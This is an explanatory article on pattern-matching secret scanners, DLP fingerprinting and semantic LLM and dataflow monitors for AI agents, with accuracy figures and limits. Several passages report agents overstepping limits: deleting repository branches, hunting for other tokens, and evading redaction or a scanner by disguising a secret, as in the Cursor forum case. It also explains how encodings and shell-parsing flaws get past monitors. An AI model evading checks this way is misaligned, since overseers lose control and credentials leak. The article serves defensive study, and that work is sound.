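# Pattern-matching detectors and semantic monitors for AI agents that disguise their actions

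## What the detectors see and how they are judged

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email client. In each tool call, the agent requests one action from the surrounding software and supplies the arguments, such as a command to run, a file to write, or a message and its recipient. Agents now write software and manage cloud servers, which involves handling passwords, access keys and private data, and they sometimes do damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such incidents. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) mentions an agent that deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

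Asking a person to approve each risky action becomes less effective the more often they are asked. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, but a rate that high suggests that many people approve them without reading. Developers have therefore handed much of the checking to software. Some of it looks for specific text, such as the fixed opening characters of one company's access keys. Other software tries to work out what an action would do, or where the data in it came from. An agent can write the same action in many ways, so a check on the wording may catch one version and miss another.

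### One session and four places to check it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a payment test fails, fix the bug and push the change to the team's repository. The agent opens the project's configuration file, which holds a live access key for the payment service. It runs the tests in a shell, reads the error, edits a line of code and pushes the change to a server that other people can reach. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and results is called the session's trajectory.

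A check can run before each tool call. Claude Code lets users attach small programs, called hooks, to fixed moments in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes one that receives a tool's name and arguments before the tool runs and can refuse the call. Its example searches shell commands for the text of a forced recursive deletion. Few products apply the same scrutiny to every call. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Even in that mode, the agent could read the configuration file without any review, while the push would normally go to the second model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, exempts actions that stay inside a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files and networks the agent can touch. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous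 human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer.

Detectors can also check what leaves the agent's environment. When the agent pushes its change to GitHub, the code-hosting site, a scanner there can refuse the push if it finds a credential inside. GitHub's *What is push protection?* lists the routes this covers, including the command line, file uploads and the site's programming interface. The scanner receives the content of the push but not the developer's request. Network rules also apply to outgoing traffic, but they check its destination. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a policy that lets the agent reach expected addresses, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

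Software can also inspect a tool's output before the model reads it. A filter at this point could remove the payment key from the configuration file's contents. The model could not then type the key into a commit, although it could still commit the whole file. This point also works well for checking web pages or documents for planted instructions. Anthropic warns users who write hooks that replacing a tool's output changes only what the model receives, and that any file the tool wrote or request it sent has already taken effect.

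Last, someone can examine the trajectory after the event. OpenAI's security team uses an AI triage agent that reads the original request, the tool activity, the approvals and the network decisions, and helps the team separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that needs escalation. This review comes too late to stop the push, but it covers the whole sequence of actions. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) value monitoring because it can expose harm that builds up over several steps, none of which looks malicious alone. Reading a key and pushing code are both ordinary in a payment project, so a reviewer needs to see both steps to find that the key went out with the code. Trajectory monitoring can also run live, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor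 that follows a session as it unfolds and can pause it.

### Three questions about the same push

A check's position determines what information it receives. How it uses that information depends on which of three questions its designers built it to answer.

Pattern-matching detectors examine only the characters in a text. They use regular expressions (formulas that describe a family of strings, such as four fixed letters followed by sixteen capitals or digits), keyword lists, scores of how random a string looks, or fingerprints of known documents. A secret scanner, which is a pattern-matching detector for passwords, keys and tokens, would search the files changed in the push for anything shaped like a payment key. The same text always produces the same result. A dummy key that a programmer invented for a test may also have that shape, and the scanner cannot distinguish it from a working key.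 Kim and colleagues describe rules of this sort as strict but inflexible, and say they take a good deal of human effort to write.

An LLM monitor is a language model that reads an agent's actions and decides whether to allow, flag or block them. Anthropic instructs its reviewing model to judge an action by its real-world effect, not its surface text. The effect of the push depends largely on where the code lands, since a commit that is routine in the team's private repository may be a leak in a public one. An LLM monitor can consider both the destination and what the developer asked for. However, running a model adds delay and expense, and its errors of judgement are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

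A dataflow monitor tracks where data came from. It labels data at the source, where the data enters the agent's work, and keeps the label attached as the agent copies or transforms the data. At the sink, an action through which the data could leave or do harm, the monitor checks the label against a policy. In the example, it would mark the payment key as secret when the agent opens the configuration file, then block any push containing data marked secret. This works whatever form the key has taken by then, provided the label has survived every step in between. Dataflow monitors can also protect the agent from incoming data, by marking a web page's text as untrusted and keeping it from influencing the agent's choice of tool calls. Their typical problem is label creep, in which cautious rules spread labels to so much data that the agent can hardly act.

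Semantic monitors are LLM monitors and dataflow monitors, which judge an action by its effect or by the origin of its data. The boundary between the two types is not always clear. Kim and colleagues list systems that use a language model to trace data flow from a session record, and others that combine fixed policies with a model's reading of unstructured text.

No method is tied to one position, either. A pattern rule can run before a command, on a push or over last month's logs. This complicates comparisons, since a scanner and an LLM monitor may disagree about the same push only because they received different input. The reviewing model in Claude Code, for instance, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so it would not receive the contents of the configuration file when the agent reads it. A fair comparison would give both detectors the same input,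 or at least report the difference.

### Disguise and ordinary encoding

Obfuscation means changing how an action or a piece of data is written while keeping what it does or means. Taken literally, this definition also covers a lot of harmless software behavior. Mail programs turn attachments into strings of letters and digits because email began as a system for plain text. Browsers replace the spaces in web addresses with codes, and build tools compress files before uploading them. These changes preserve the content but can alter the characters that a pattern would match.

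A user can correctly write a file's location as a full path, a path relative to the current folder, or a path with a shorthand for the home folder. Claude Code expands these into the full path for its file tools before a hook runs, so that a rule about a protected folder works whichever form the user chose. On Windows, however, the expanded path contains backslashes, so a rule can fail even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Anthropic notes that a rule written with forward slashes never matches such a path, and the call proceeds as if the hook had nothing to block.

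Ordinary encoding serves a practical purpose, such as saving space or giving a receiving program the form it needs, while an agent that obfuscates chooses a form to change what a checker or reader will find. Both can produce identical characters, so the text alone is often not enough to tell them apart. Better evidence comes from the agent's written reasoning, the requirements of the task, or a check that had just blocked the plain version of the same action. A missed credential is a real miss whatever the reason for its form, but it is evidence of evasion only when there is also evidence of this kind. The overlap also limits how strict a rule can be, because flagging every encoded string would block ordinary attachments and web addresses along with disguised keys.

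### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might act in ways its user would not approve. The agent may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal but going too far. In one logged case, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens it might use. The agent may also make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic evaluates every model it releases for this, and wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing it in practice at the time.

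An agent acting on an honest mistake has no reason to disguise what it does. If it confuses the production database with a test copy, for example, it writes the command plainly. When instructions are injected, the attacker has the motive and can dictate a disguised action for the agent to repeat, so the model needs no motive of its own. A misaligned model may have a reason to disguise its actions from the start, if its goal depends on nobody noticing them.

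Overeagerness is less straightforward because an overeager agent at first has no reason for secrecy. Anthropic finds the behaviour tricky to catch because it resembles reasonable problem-solving. The agent gains a motive to disguise its actions when it meets a check. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a main agent optimised to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, and OpenAI has reported a case in which a model disguised an access token after a scanner had blocked it. Obfuscation does not by itself reveal a hostile goal, since it can also result when an agent is refused and keeps trying to complete its task.

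The companies also classify unwanted actions differently. OpenAI uses "misaligned" for unwanted actions that its model took while working on what the user had asked for, but many of these would fall under overeagerness on Anthropic's list, so published counts of misaligned actions are hard to compare.

The causes also matter for testing, because a detector's results on honest, plainly written mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, are a poor guide to how well it handles elaborate, disguised attacks, and vice versa.

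### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Imagine a tester who runs a detector on 200 actions, half of them harmful, and gets these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

If a detector flags 90 of 100 harmful cases and 5 of 100 harmless ones, its recall, or detection rate, is 90%, the share of harmful cases it catches. Some publications instead report the false-negative rate, the share of harmful cases it misses, which is 10% here. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which is 90 of 95, or about 95%.

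Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only the row below it, but precision uses both, so it depends on how many cases the tester put in each. Real traffic is not balanced like a test set can be. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer refused 7 actions out of 10,000. When harmful actions are that rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even if recall and the false-positive rate are the same as in the test. A precision of 95% on a balanced test set therefore does not predict precision in use.

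The other two figures may also shift, because the cases differ. Real dangerous actions are scarce. Anthropic had 52 real examples of overeager behaviour for one evaluation and generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Synthetic attacks can be easier to spot than real ones, or much harder. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, built one set of attacks to find where the reviewer fails, so Anthropic cautions against treating the miss rate on that set as the miss rate on real traffic. Similarly, a test set of harmless, tidy code with no encoded strings would understate the false alarms from a rule that flags encoding.

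Recall also depends on what the tester counts as harmful. Trębacz and colleagues measured 99.3% recall on prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they added categories such as destructive deletion and tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer allowed actions it judged not serious enough to stop. The researchers often agreed with those judgements. Recall also depends on whether the test counts actions or whole sessions. One of their benchmarks counts a session as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one action in it, which gives a detector several chances to catch a harmful session but just as many to raise a false alarm on a harmless session of the same length.

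## How secret scanners and data-loss-prevention rules work

The payment key in the example push is easy to recognise if the payment company gives all its keys the same opening characters and length. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 regular expressions for particular providers' credentials. Passwords have no common shape, so GitHub uses an AI model to look for them. Many other credentials are random-looking strings with no distinctive prefix, so a scanner needs several weaker tests to tell them apart from harmless identifiers.

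### From candidate string to working key

A scanner starts by running its regular expressions over each file or change. For example, an expression can find an Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key because the key begins with the letters AKIA and has a fixed length. Many expressions also restrict the characters around the key, so that they do not match the middle of a longer string. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, points out that such a rule matches a key together with its surroundings, and that developers usually test it only on keys between quotation marks.

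This first step collects far more strings than there are secrets. SecretBench, a public benchmark, was built by running 761 expressions over 818 GitHub repositories and labelling the results by hand. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) counts 15,084 true secrets among the benchmark's 97,479 candidates, or about 15%.

To thin out the candidates, many scanners use Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string uses its characters. If each distinct character i makes up a share pᵢ of the string, its entropy in bits per character is

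H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The invented string "aaaabbcc" is half a, a quarter b and a quarter c, so H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5. All eight characters in "k7Qx2mZp" are different, so each has a share of one eighth and H = 8 × ⅛ × 3 = 3. The second string looks more like a key and gets the higher score.

The measure ignores the order of the characters and whether they spell anything, so "password" scores 2.75, almost as much as the random string. It also penalises short strings, because n characters can never score more than log₂ n. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, sets its cutoff for generic secrets at 3.5, according to *Rare Not Random*, a post by its creator. No string of fewer than 12 characters can reach that score, and many passwords are shorter.

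The post proposes a different filter, based on how language models split text into tokens. Common words become single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into many short ones. Dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens gives a "token efficiency", which is low for strings that rarely occur in ordinary text. A sample key of 24 characters breaks into 22 tokens, for a score of 1.1, well under the proposed cutoff of 2.5. On CredData, a collection of labelled credentials and lookalikes from real repositories, token efficiency had 98.6% recall and 57.3% precision, against 70.4% and 21.1% for the entropy filter. Also discarding strings that contained ordinary words closed much of the gap in precision, but entropy still missed about a third of the secrets. These figures cover only the filtering of strings already flagged as candidates. The scoring script was written with an AI model's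 help, and the post warns of labelling errors in the data. Token efficiency also does badly on passwords made of words, such as "password123".

Scanners also use nearby words as evidence. A random string of forty characters could be a file's checksum, but beside a variable named "aws_secret" it is probably a credential. In Mishra's study, twelve of the main scanner's 43 rules require such a keyword. Keywords can also distort a test. Mishra first placed the test keys in a variable called SECRET and measured 100% detection, because the scanner's general keyword rules matched the variable's name and hid failures in the rules under test.

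Some credentials work only in pairs. For example, an AWS access key has a public identifier and a secret part, and a program needs both to authenticate. GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* explains that GitHub's scanner reports such a pair only when both parts are in the same file. This reduces false alarms, since the identifier alone doesn't grant access, but a project that stores the two parts in separate files gets no alert.

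Finally, a scanner can check with the issuer whether the credential works. TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, does this for the more than 800 types of key it detects. According to Truffle Security's *Introducing TruffleHog v3*, it checks an AWS key by calling an Amazon service that returns the caller's identity. The request must be harmless, so the company looks for services that return basic account information and change nothing. Leon's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* explains that the replies need careful reading, because one provider returns an error when a valid key has used up its allowance, and another reports success for almost every request and puts the actual result in the body of the reply.

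If the issuer accepts a key, it is almost certainly live. A rejection is weaker evidence that the key is dead, since the scanner may have sent the request to an outdated address. A network failure is not evidence either way. Some secrets have no issuer that can check them. GitHub offers no validity checks for passwords or for its generic patterns, which include private keys and database addresses.

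A single rule can combine all these tests. A sample rule in the documentation of *pleno-dlp*, a scanner, lists two keywords, a regular expression, a minimum entropy of 3.5 and an address for the live check.

### How DLP software recognises records and documents

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing data for content that must not leave an organisation. It uses patterns too, but it often has an advantage over a secret scanner because the organisation already holds the data it wants to protect, so the software can compare outgoing text with the originals.

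For payment cards and some identity numbers, the software also verifies a checksum, an extra digit calculated from the others. Card numbers use the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. For the invented number 582148, the sum is 8 + 8 + 1 + 4 + 8 + 1 = 30, so it passes. Nine out of ten random numbers fail, which removes most order numbers and timestamps that happen to have the right length. The other tenth still pass, as do the dummy card numbers that programmers use for testing.

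Exact matching can distinguish a real customer's number from a dummy. The organisation first supplies the fields it wants to protect, such as customer numbers and surnames. The software standardises each value and runs it through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse. It stores only the codes. When a message goes out, the software picks out possible values, hashes them the same way and looks them up. A policy can require several fields from the same record, since a surname alone would match many harmless emails. Hashing keeps readable records out of the detector, but it protects short values poorly. A thief with the table could hash all one billion nine-digit numbers and compare the results with the stored codes, unless the software mixes a secret value into each calculation.

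DLP software uses fingerprints to recognize text from documents such as contracts and source files, which have no single value to look up. It divides each document into overlapping runs of n characters or words, called n-grams, and hashes each one. It then does the same to outgoing text and counts the shared hashes to measure how much of the document that text contains.

Hashing every run from scratch would be slow. A rolling hash updates the previous result instead. Suppose that the text is 31415 and each run has three digits. The first run has the value 314. To get the next, the software subtracts the 300 that came from the departing 3, multiplies by ten and adds the new digit, which gives 141. In general, with a fixed base b,

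new hash = (old hash − outgoing character × bⁿ⁻¹) × b + incoming character

and the software keeps only the remainder after division by a large number. The work per character stays the same however long the runs are. Michael Rabin's method of 1981 applies the idea to polynomials. *SAIC* (2017), a paper on finding configuration files, describes how it divides by a randomly chosen polynomial that has no smaller factors. With enough bits, the chance that two different strings share a fingerprint becomes very small.

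Storing every hash of a large archive takes a lot of space, so many systems keep only a sample. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey, stresses that whether to keep a run's hash must depend only on the run itself, so that the same passage yields the same hashes in every document. One method, Hailstorm, hashes the individual words and keeps a run if its first or last word has the smallest hash in the run.

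Fingerprints survive some editing, since changing one word affects only the runs that contain it. But counting shared runs ignores their order. In *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of the secret "abcdefg", which contains five three-letter runs. A text that happens to include "efg", "cde" and "abc" in different places matches three of the five without leaking anything. Shorter runs tolerate more editing but produce more of these coincidental matches.

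Shu and colleagues detect leaks with sequence alignment, a method biologists use to compare strands of DNA. Their software looks for the best match between the secret and the outgoing text, preserving order but allowing gaps, and reports a leak if the score passes a threshold. This handles changes that ordinary software makes, such as when a web form replaces spaces with plus signs, formatting tags are scattered through a document, or a message includes only one page of a two-page document. Alignment takes a lot of computation, so they compare samples of both texts and run the alignment on a graphics processor, where their prototype inspected 400 megabits per second.

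Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, used n-grams that can skip words and sorted the words within each one, so text can still match after words are inserted or reordered. Their method also leaves out passages that are not confidential, such as standard wording that appears in many documents. Huang (2018), in *Novel Mechanism for Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leakage*, found that most work on altered leaks still dealt only with simple additions and deletions. Shu and colleagues limit their claims to accidental leaks and leave deliberate ones, especially encrypted ones, as an open problem.

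### Accuracy on undisguised secrets

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, followed by Gitleaks at 46%. Gitleaks had the highest recall, at 88%, followed by SpectralOps at 67% and TruffleHog at 52%. Most false alarms came from overly general regular expressions and poorly applied entropy tests, while the misses came from faulty expressions, skipped file types and missing rules. The versions they tested are now several years old. The recall figures may also be somewhat too high, because the benchmark contains only secrets that at least one of the 761 original expressions had matched.

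Later results differ so much that no single accuracy figure describes a scanner. *IssueGuard* (2026) tested scanners on issue reports, the public notes in which users describe software faults. Mishra generated artificial keys from the scanners' own rules. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, used code that live web applications send to visitors' browsers. TruffleHog took part in all of these studies, in different versions and configurations:

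| Study | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Basak and colleagues | Code repositories | 25% or less | 52% |
| *IssueGuard* | Issue reports | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Mishra | Generated keys, one per file | 100% | 60% |
| Gorijala | Code from live web applications | 89.9% | 36.6% |

Mishra's study shows how much the layout of a test can affect detection rates. TruffleHog found none of the AWS access keys that stood alone in a file, but all of those that appeared with their companion secret. Across all the types in this experiment, its detection rate rose from 0.667 for lone keys to 0.833 with companions, and was 0.828 in a realistic settings file. The 60% in the table comes from a test that suited TruffleHog badly, so it is a lower bound. TruffleHog also ran without live checks because the test environment had no network access.

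Mishra declines to rank the three scanners in the study, even though Mishra's own had the highest raw recall. The test contained 400 keys, 40 of each of ten types, and every scanner caught either all 40 keys of a type or none, so the comparison rests on ten observations rather than 400. Mishra's scanner caught all ten types and TruffleHog caught six, so they disagreed on four. If the two were equally good, the probability of all four disagreements favouring the same scanner would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Settling the question would require more types of key, because more keys of the same types would add no information.

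False alarms also depended on the material. Mishra's scanner raised 17 on invented lookalikes, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code, Mishra's scanner had the fewest findings, 10, compared with about 61 for Gitleaks and 68 for TruffleHog. But most of the other two scanners' findings came from the repository of Mishra's own scanner, which is full of sample keys that Mishra's scanner is configured to ignore. In the three independent projects combined, Mishra's scanner had 10 findings, Gitleaks had 12 and TruffleHog had 27, so most of its lead over Gitleaks disappears.

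Scanners can miss even an ordinary key in an ordinary file. Mishra placed keys in twelve settings, such as configuration files, web addresses and lists. In ten of them, the rules in Mishra's scanner caught at least 99.7% of the keys. The rate dropped to 52% when a key ended in one particular character that its format allows, which would affect one in 64 of one email provider's keys. Gitleaks had a separate fault: it missed six of the nine key types it detects when certain punctuation followed the key. All the faulty rules had passed their projects' own tests.

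Gorijala's study covers keys that never appear in a repository because build tools insert them when assembling a website's code. A security assessment of about 2,000 web assets at one organisation found 113 that exposed live credentials, and 194 of these credentials form the benchmark. Among the nine scanners tested, SecretSifter had 86.3% precision and 77.8% recall. Titus, which examines the structure of the code around a string, had 78.4% precision and 20.6% recall. SecretFinder, which uses broad expressions, found 32.5% of the credentials but raised 1,402 false alarms, because compressed web code contains many random-looking identifiers.

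Gorijala developed SecretSifter, and a language model helped make the answer key. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted the candidates, a model from another company checked them, and an analyst reviewed the results and added 27 credentials that Claude had missed. No scanner would be penalized for missing a credential that both Claude and the analyst had missed. To make the comparison fairer, Gorijala gave four rival scanners extra rules for the most common credential types in the benchmark. On a subset of 129 credentials, these rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%.

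The extra rules did not remove SecretSifter's advantage. In a second paper, *SecretSifter* (2026), Gorijala acknowledges developing several of the tool's detection categories with prior knowledge of this organisation's credentials. Two of these categories, keys for a Microsoft gateway service and encrypted settings, make up 91 of the 194 credentials, and TruffleHog found none of those 91. The breakdown by type also credits SecretSifter with 189 detections, which is hard to reconcile with the headline total of 151. Gorijala attributes the difference to credentials with more than one label, but the category sizes already add up to exactly 194, the number of credentials. The study is good evidence that rules written for a particular environment work better there than general ones. It is much weaker evidence of how SecretSifter would do elsewhere, and the second paper reports that, with the extra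 rules, the best rivals were statistically indistinguishable from it on unencrypted text.

None of these benchmarks covers everything an agent handles. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. A skill may contain a credential in a plain-language instruction, or it may print one to the screen, and the printed text then enters the model's context. According to the study, existing detectors do not cover these channels, so a scanner's recall may be lower on an agent's session than on repositories.

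### Language models as a second stage

A person can easily dismiss most false alarms by reading the lines around the string, and a language model can do the same. *IssueGuard* uses CodeBERT, a small model trained on code and text, to filter out placeholders and other lookalikes. It reached 92.5% precision and 92.9% recall. On the same kind of text, TruffleHog had about one point more recall but only 55.4% precision.

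In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested the approach with larger models. They gave each model candidate strings from SecretBench with 200 characters of surrounding code and asked whether each string was a secret. LLaMA-3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did best after further training on 24,000 labelled examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), rose from 0.41 to 0.985 with this training. On a test set of 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, the further-trained model made 4 false alarms and missed 37 secrets.

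Testing on a balanced set overstates precision, though only modestly here. If only 3.4% of candidates were genuine and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 3,316 out of 100,000 candidates and wrongly flag about 258, for a precision of 93%. Repetition in the data is a more serious concern. Basak and colleagues count only 4,457 distinct secrets among SecretBench's 15,084. If copies of the same secret landed in both the training and test sets, which random selection makes likely, the model may have classified some test secrets correctly because it had seen them in training.

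The score also leaves out every secret that the regular expressions missed, because the model never received those strings. The model can greatly improve precision, but it cannot raise recall above that of the expressions. The recall of the whole system is the recall of the expressions multiplied by that of the model. If the expressions catch 88% of secrets, as Gitleaks did in the study by Basak and colleagues, and the model keeps 97.5% of those, the system catches about 86%.

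Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Argus* that fewer than 3.4% of 2,000 randomly chosen TruffleHog findings from public repositories were genuine leaks. Two security specialists reviewed the findings, and a third settled disagreements. Their system, Argus, keeps TruffleHog as the first stage and passes its findings to a group of language-model agents. The agents check the string itself, then the text around it, and finally how the rest of the project uses it. For a private key stored in its own file, for example, they look for the program that loads it, since a key that a payment program reads is probably real.

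On 97 cases, Argus reached 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall, at a total cost of $2.21. Most of the improvement came from the third check, a search of the wider project, which raised accuracy from 77% to 95%. The test is small, and its cases all came from a TruffleHog scan, so it omits any secrets that the scan missed. The test by Rahman and colleagues has the same limitation.

A model can avoid that limit by reading all the text itself. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a model that marks secrets directly in a file, and its test on CredData scores the marked words instead of judging a list of candidates. But the model has to process every line, and nearly all of them contain nothing of interest.

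### Speed, repeatability and reasons

Rules remain the usual first stage largely because they are fast. In *Rare Not Random*, calculating a candidate's entropy took 4.55 microseconds and calculating its token efficiency took 11.75. The model in Rahman and colleagues' study needed 0.19 seconds per candidate on a powerful graphics card, roughly 40,000 times as long as the entropy test. For all of SecretBench's candidates, the entropy test would take less than half a second, and the model would take more than five hours if it processed them one at a time. Matching the regular expressions takes longer than either filter but is still quick enough to run on every push.

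Rules also give repeatable results. When Mishra reran the main experiments with the same settings, every detection result was identical. Rahman and colleagues found that their model sometimes judged the same string differently depending on its context. Some of this variation is desirable, because a sample key in a manual should be judged differently from the same key in a payment program, but they traced some of the model's misses to minor differences in context. SecretSifter can use a language model to mark findings as real or false, but Gorijala leaves the severity rating to fixed rules so that it does not vary with the model's output. A live check makes a scanner less repeatable, because the issuer may cancel a key between scans.

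The third strength is that anyone with access to a rule can work out why it matched or missed a string. Mishra traced the misses in Gitleaks to a short list of permitted characters in its public configuration file, and confirmed that none of the characters that caused misses were on it. A developer can correct such a fault and run the same tests again to check that the correction hasn't broken anything else. When Mishra repaired the other scanner, the first correction fixed all five faulty rules but stopped two of them from matching keys they had previously caught. Repeating the tests with an added case revealed the problem, and a second correction fixed the rules without creating new misses or false alarms in the tests.

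## Why rewriting defeats pattern matching, and how far normalisation helps

The faulty rules that Mishra repaired had missed keys they were meant to match. But a rule that works exactly as its author intended can still miss a secret if someone writes the secret another way. For example, a rule that looks for six digits in a row catches the invented card number "582148" but misses "five eight two one four eight", which a reader can use just as well.

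The author can widen the rule to accept either a digit or its English name in each position. Six positions allow 2⁶ = 64 mixtures of digits and names, and one regular expression covers them all. If each of the five gaps may also be empty or hold a space, a comma or a hyphen, the count rises to 64 × 4⁵ = 65,536, and a slightly longer expression covers those too. Rules can handle many variants if the author foresees how the text will vary. The wider rule still misses the number written in Spanish, or described as one more than 582147. A rule selects strings by their form, and the same information can take unlimited forms. The same applies to actions, since programmers can nearly always rewrite a command without changing its effect.

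### Forms that no rule covers

Antivirus companies met this problem long before AI agents existed. A classic virus scanner searches programs for a signature, a sequence of instructions specific to one virus. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, tested three commercial scanners on four known viruses, and every scanner detected all four. The researchers then rewrote the viruses without changing their behaviour, by adding instructions that do nothing and by shuffling the code while preserving the order in which it runs. No scanner detected any of the rewritten versions. Two of the viruses had peaked in 1996 and 1998, so the companies had had years to study them.

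A signature can allow for do-nothing instructions between any two steps. Most scanners of the time already used regular expressions, but Christodorescu and Jha concluded that matching the text of a program was no longer enough. Their tool, SAFE, first works out the order in which the instructions would run, which undoes the shuffling. It then labels each step by what it does, marks steps that have no effect as irrelevant, and replaces the names of storage locations with placeholders. Finally, it searches for a path through the program that matches a description of the virus in similar terms. SAFE detected all the rewritten viruses. The test was small, and SAFE's developers chose the rewrites themselves and left out encryption, but the scanners failed on the same files.

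Cursor, which makes a coding agent, ran into the same weakness in 2026. Its cloud agents can use secrets such as access keys, and its software replaces those secrets with a placeholder wherever they appear in a tool's output. In a thread on the company's forum, *Agent was able to print Runtime secret*, a user reported that an agent had displayed a test secret anyway. The agent said that its direct attempts to print the value were redacted, so it looked for another route and obtained a transformed copy. Cursor staff confirmed that the redaction searches the output for the secret as a substring, so it catches direct prints and file reads but misses output in which the secret no longer appears as one unbroken, unaltered string. They called this a known limitation, and the thread ends without a fix or a date for one.

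Cursor's software can compare the output with the original secret, as DLP software does with customer records, but this does not help once the secret's characters have changed. The software could also calculate the secret's common encodings in advance and search for those. That would probably catch most ordinary encodings, but it would miss any that were not on the list.

### Two interpretations of the same text

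A checker can also fail when it has the right characters but interprets them differently from the program that will act on them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, found this problem in network intrusion detection systems, which copy passing traffic and search it for strings known from earlier attacks. Such a monitor has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet. For example, most operating systems discard a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones accept it, and a computer that has run out of memory discards even valid packets. The monitor often cannot tell from the traffic alone whether the computer accepted a packet.

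If the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver discards, or ignores one that the receiver keeps, the two assemble different text. The monitor then searches the wrong text, and improving its list of strings does not help. Ptacek and Newsham devised attacks that exploit each of these mistakes, and a third kind that overloads the monitor so that traffic passes unmonitored. They tested four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every kind of attack.

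Shell commands create a similar difficulty. Before a shell runs a command, it interprets quotation marks, fills in variables and splits the line into words, so a checker has to reproduce those steps to know what the command will do. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records that errors in parsing shell commands let attackers bypass Claude Code's check for commands that only read data and run arbitrary code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) adds that an attacker needed to get untrusted text into the agent's context to exploit it reliably, and that users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared in December 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists severity scores of 8.7 and 9.8 out of ten on two versions of the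 standard scale.

A check that recognises harmless commands should be safer than one that recognises harmful ones, because an unfamiliar command doesn't qualify as harmless and gets more scrutiny. The Claude Code flaw removed that protection. If the parser misreads a command, the check can treat a harmful action as harmless.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Better rules and parsers close particular gaps, but no program can close all of them. Cohen (1984) proved this for viruses in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. Suppose that a program D could always correctly determine whether any other program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other files only if D classifies it as not a virus. D would be wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and spreads if D doesn't, so no such D can exist.

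Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Evans takes any program P, redirects its changes to temporary copies of files so that P cannot infect anything itself, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program behaves like a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program finishes, so no such detector can exist. Evans notes that similar arguments apply to almost any program behaviour. If the last step sends out a password, for instance, the same reasoning rules out a perfect leak detector.

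Evans also warns against overstating the result. It assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and it rules out only a detector that always reaches an answer and is right about every program. A detector could avoid misses by blocking everything it cannot analyse, but it would also block many harmless programs. Cohen accepted that practical detectors would miss some viruses and flag some harmless programs, since some scheme can catch any given virus but some virus can escape any given scheme. The theorem limits semantic monitors as well as rules, because Cohen extended the argument to detection by behaviour.

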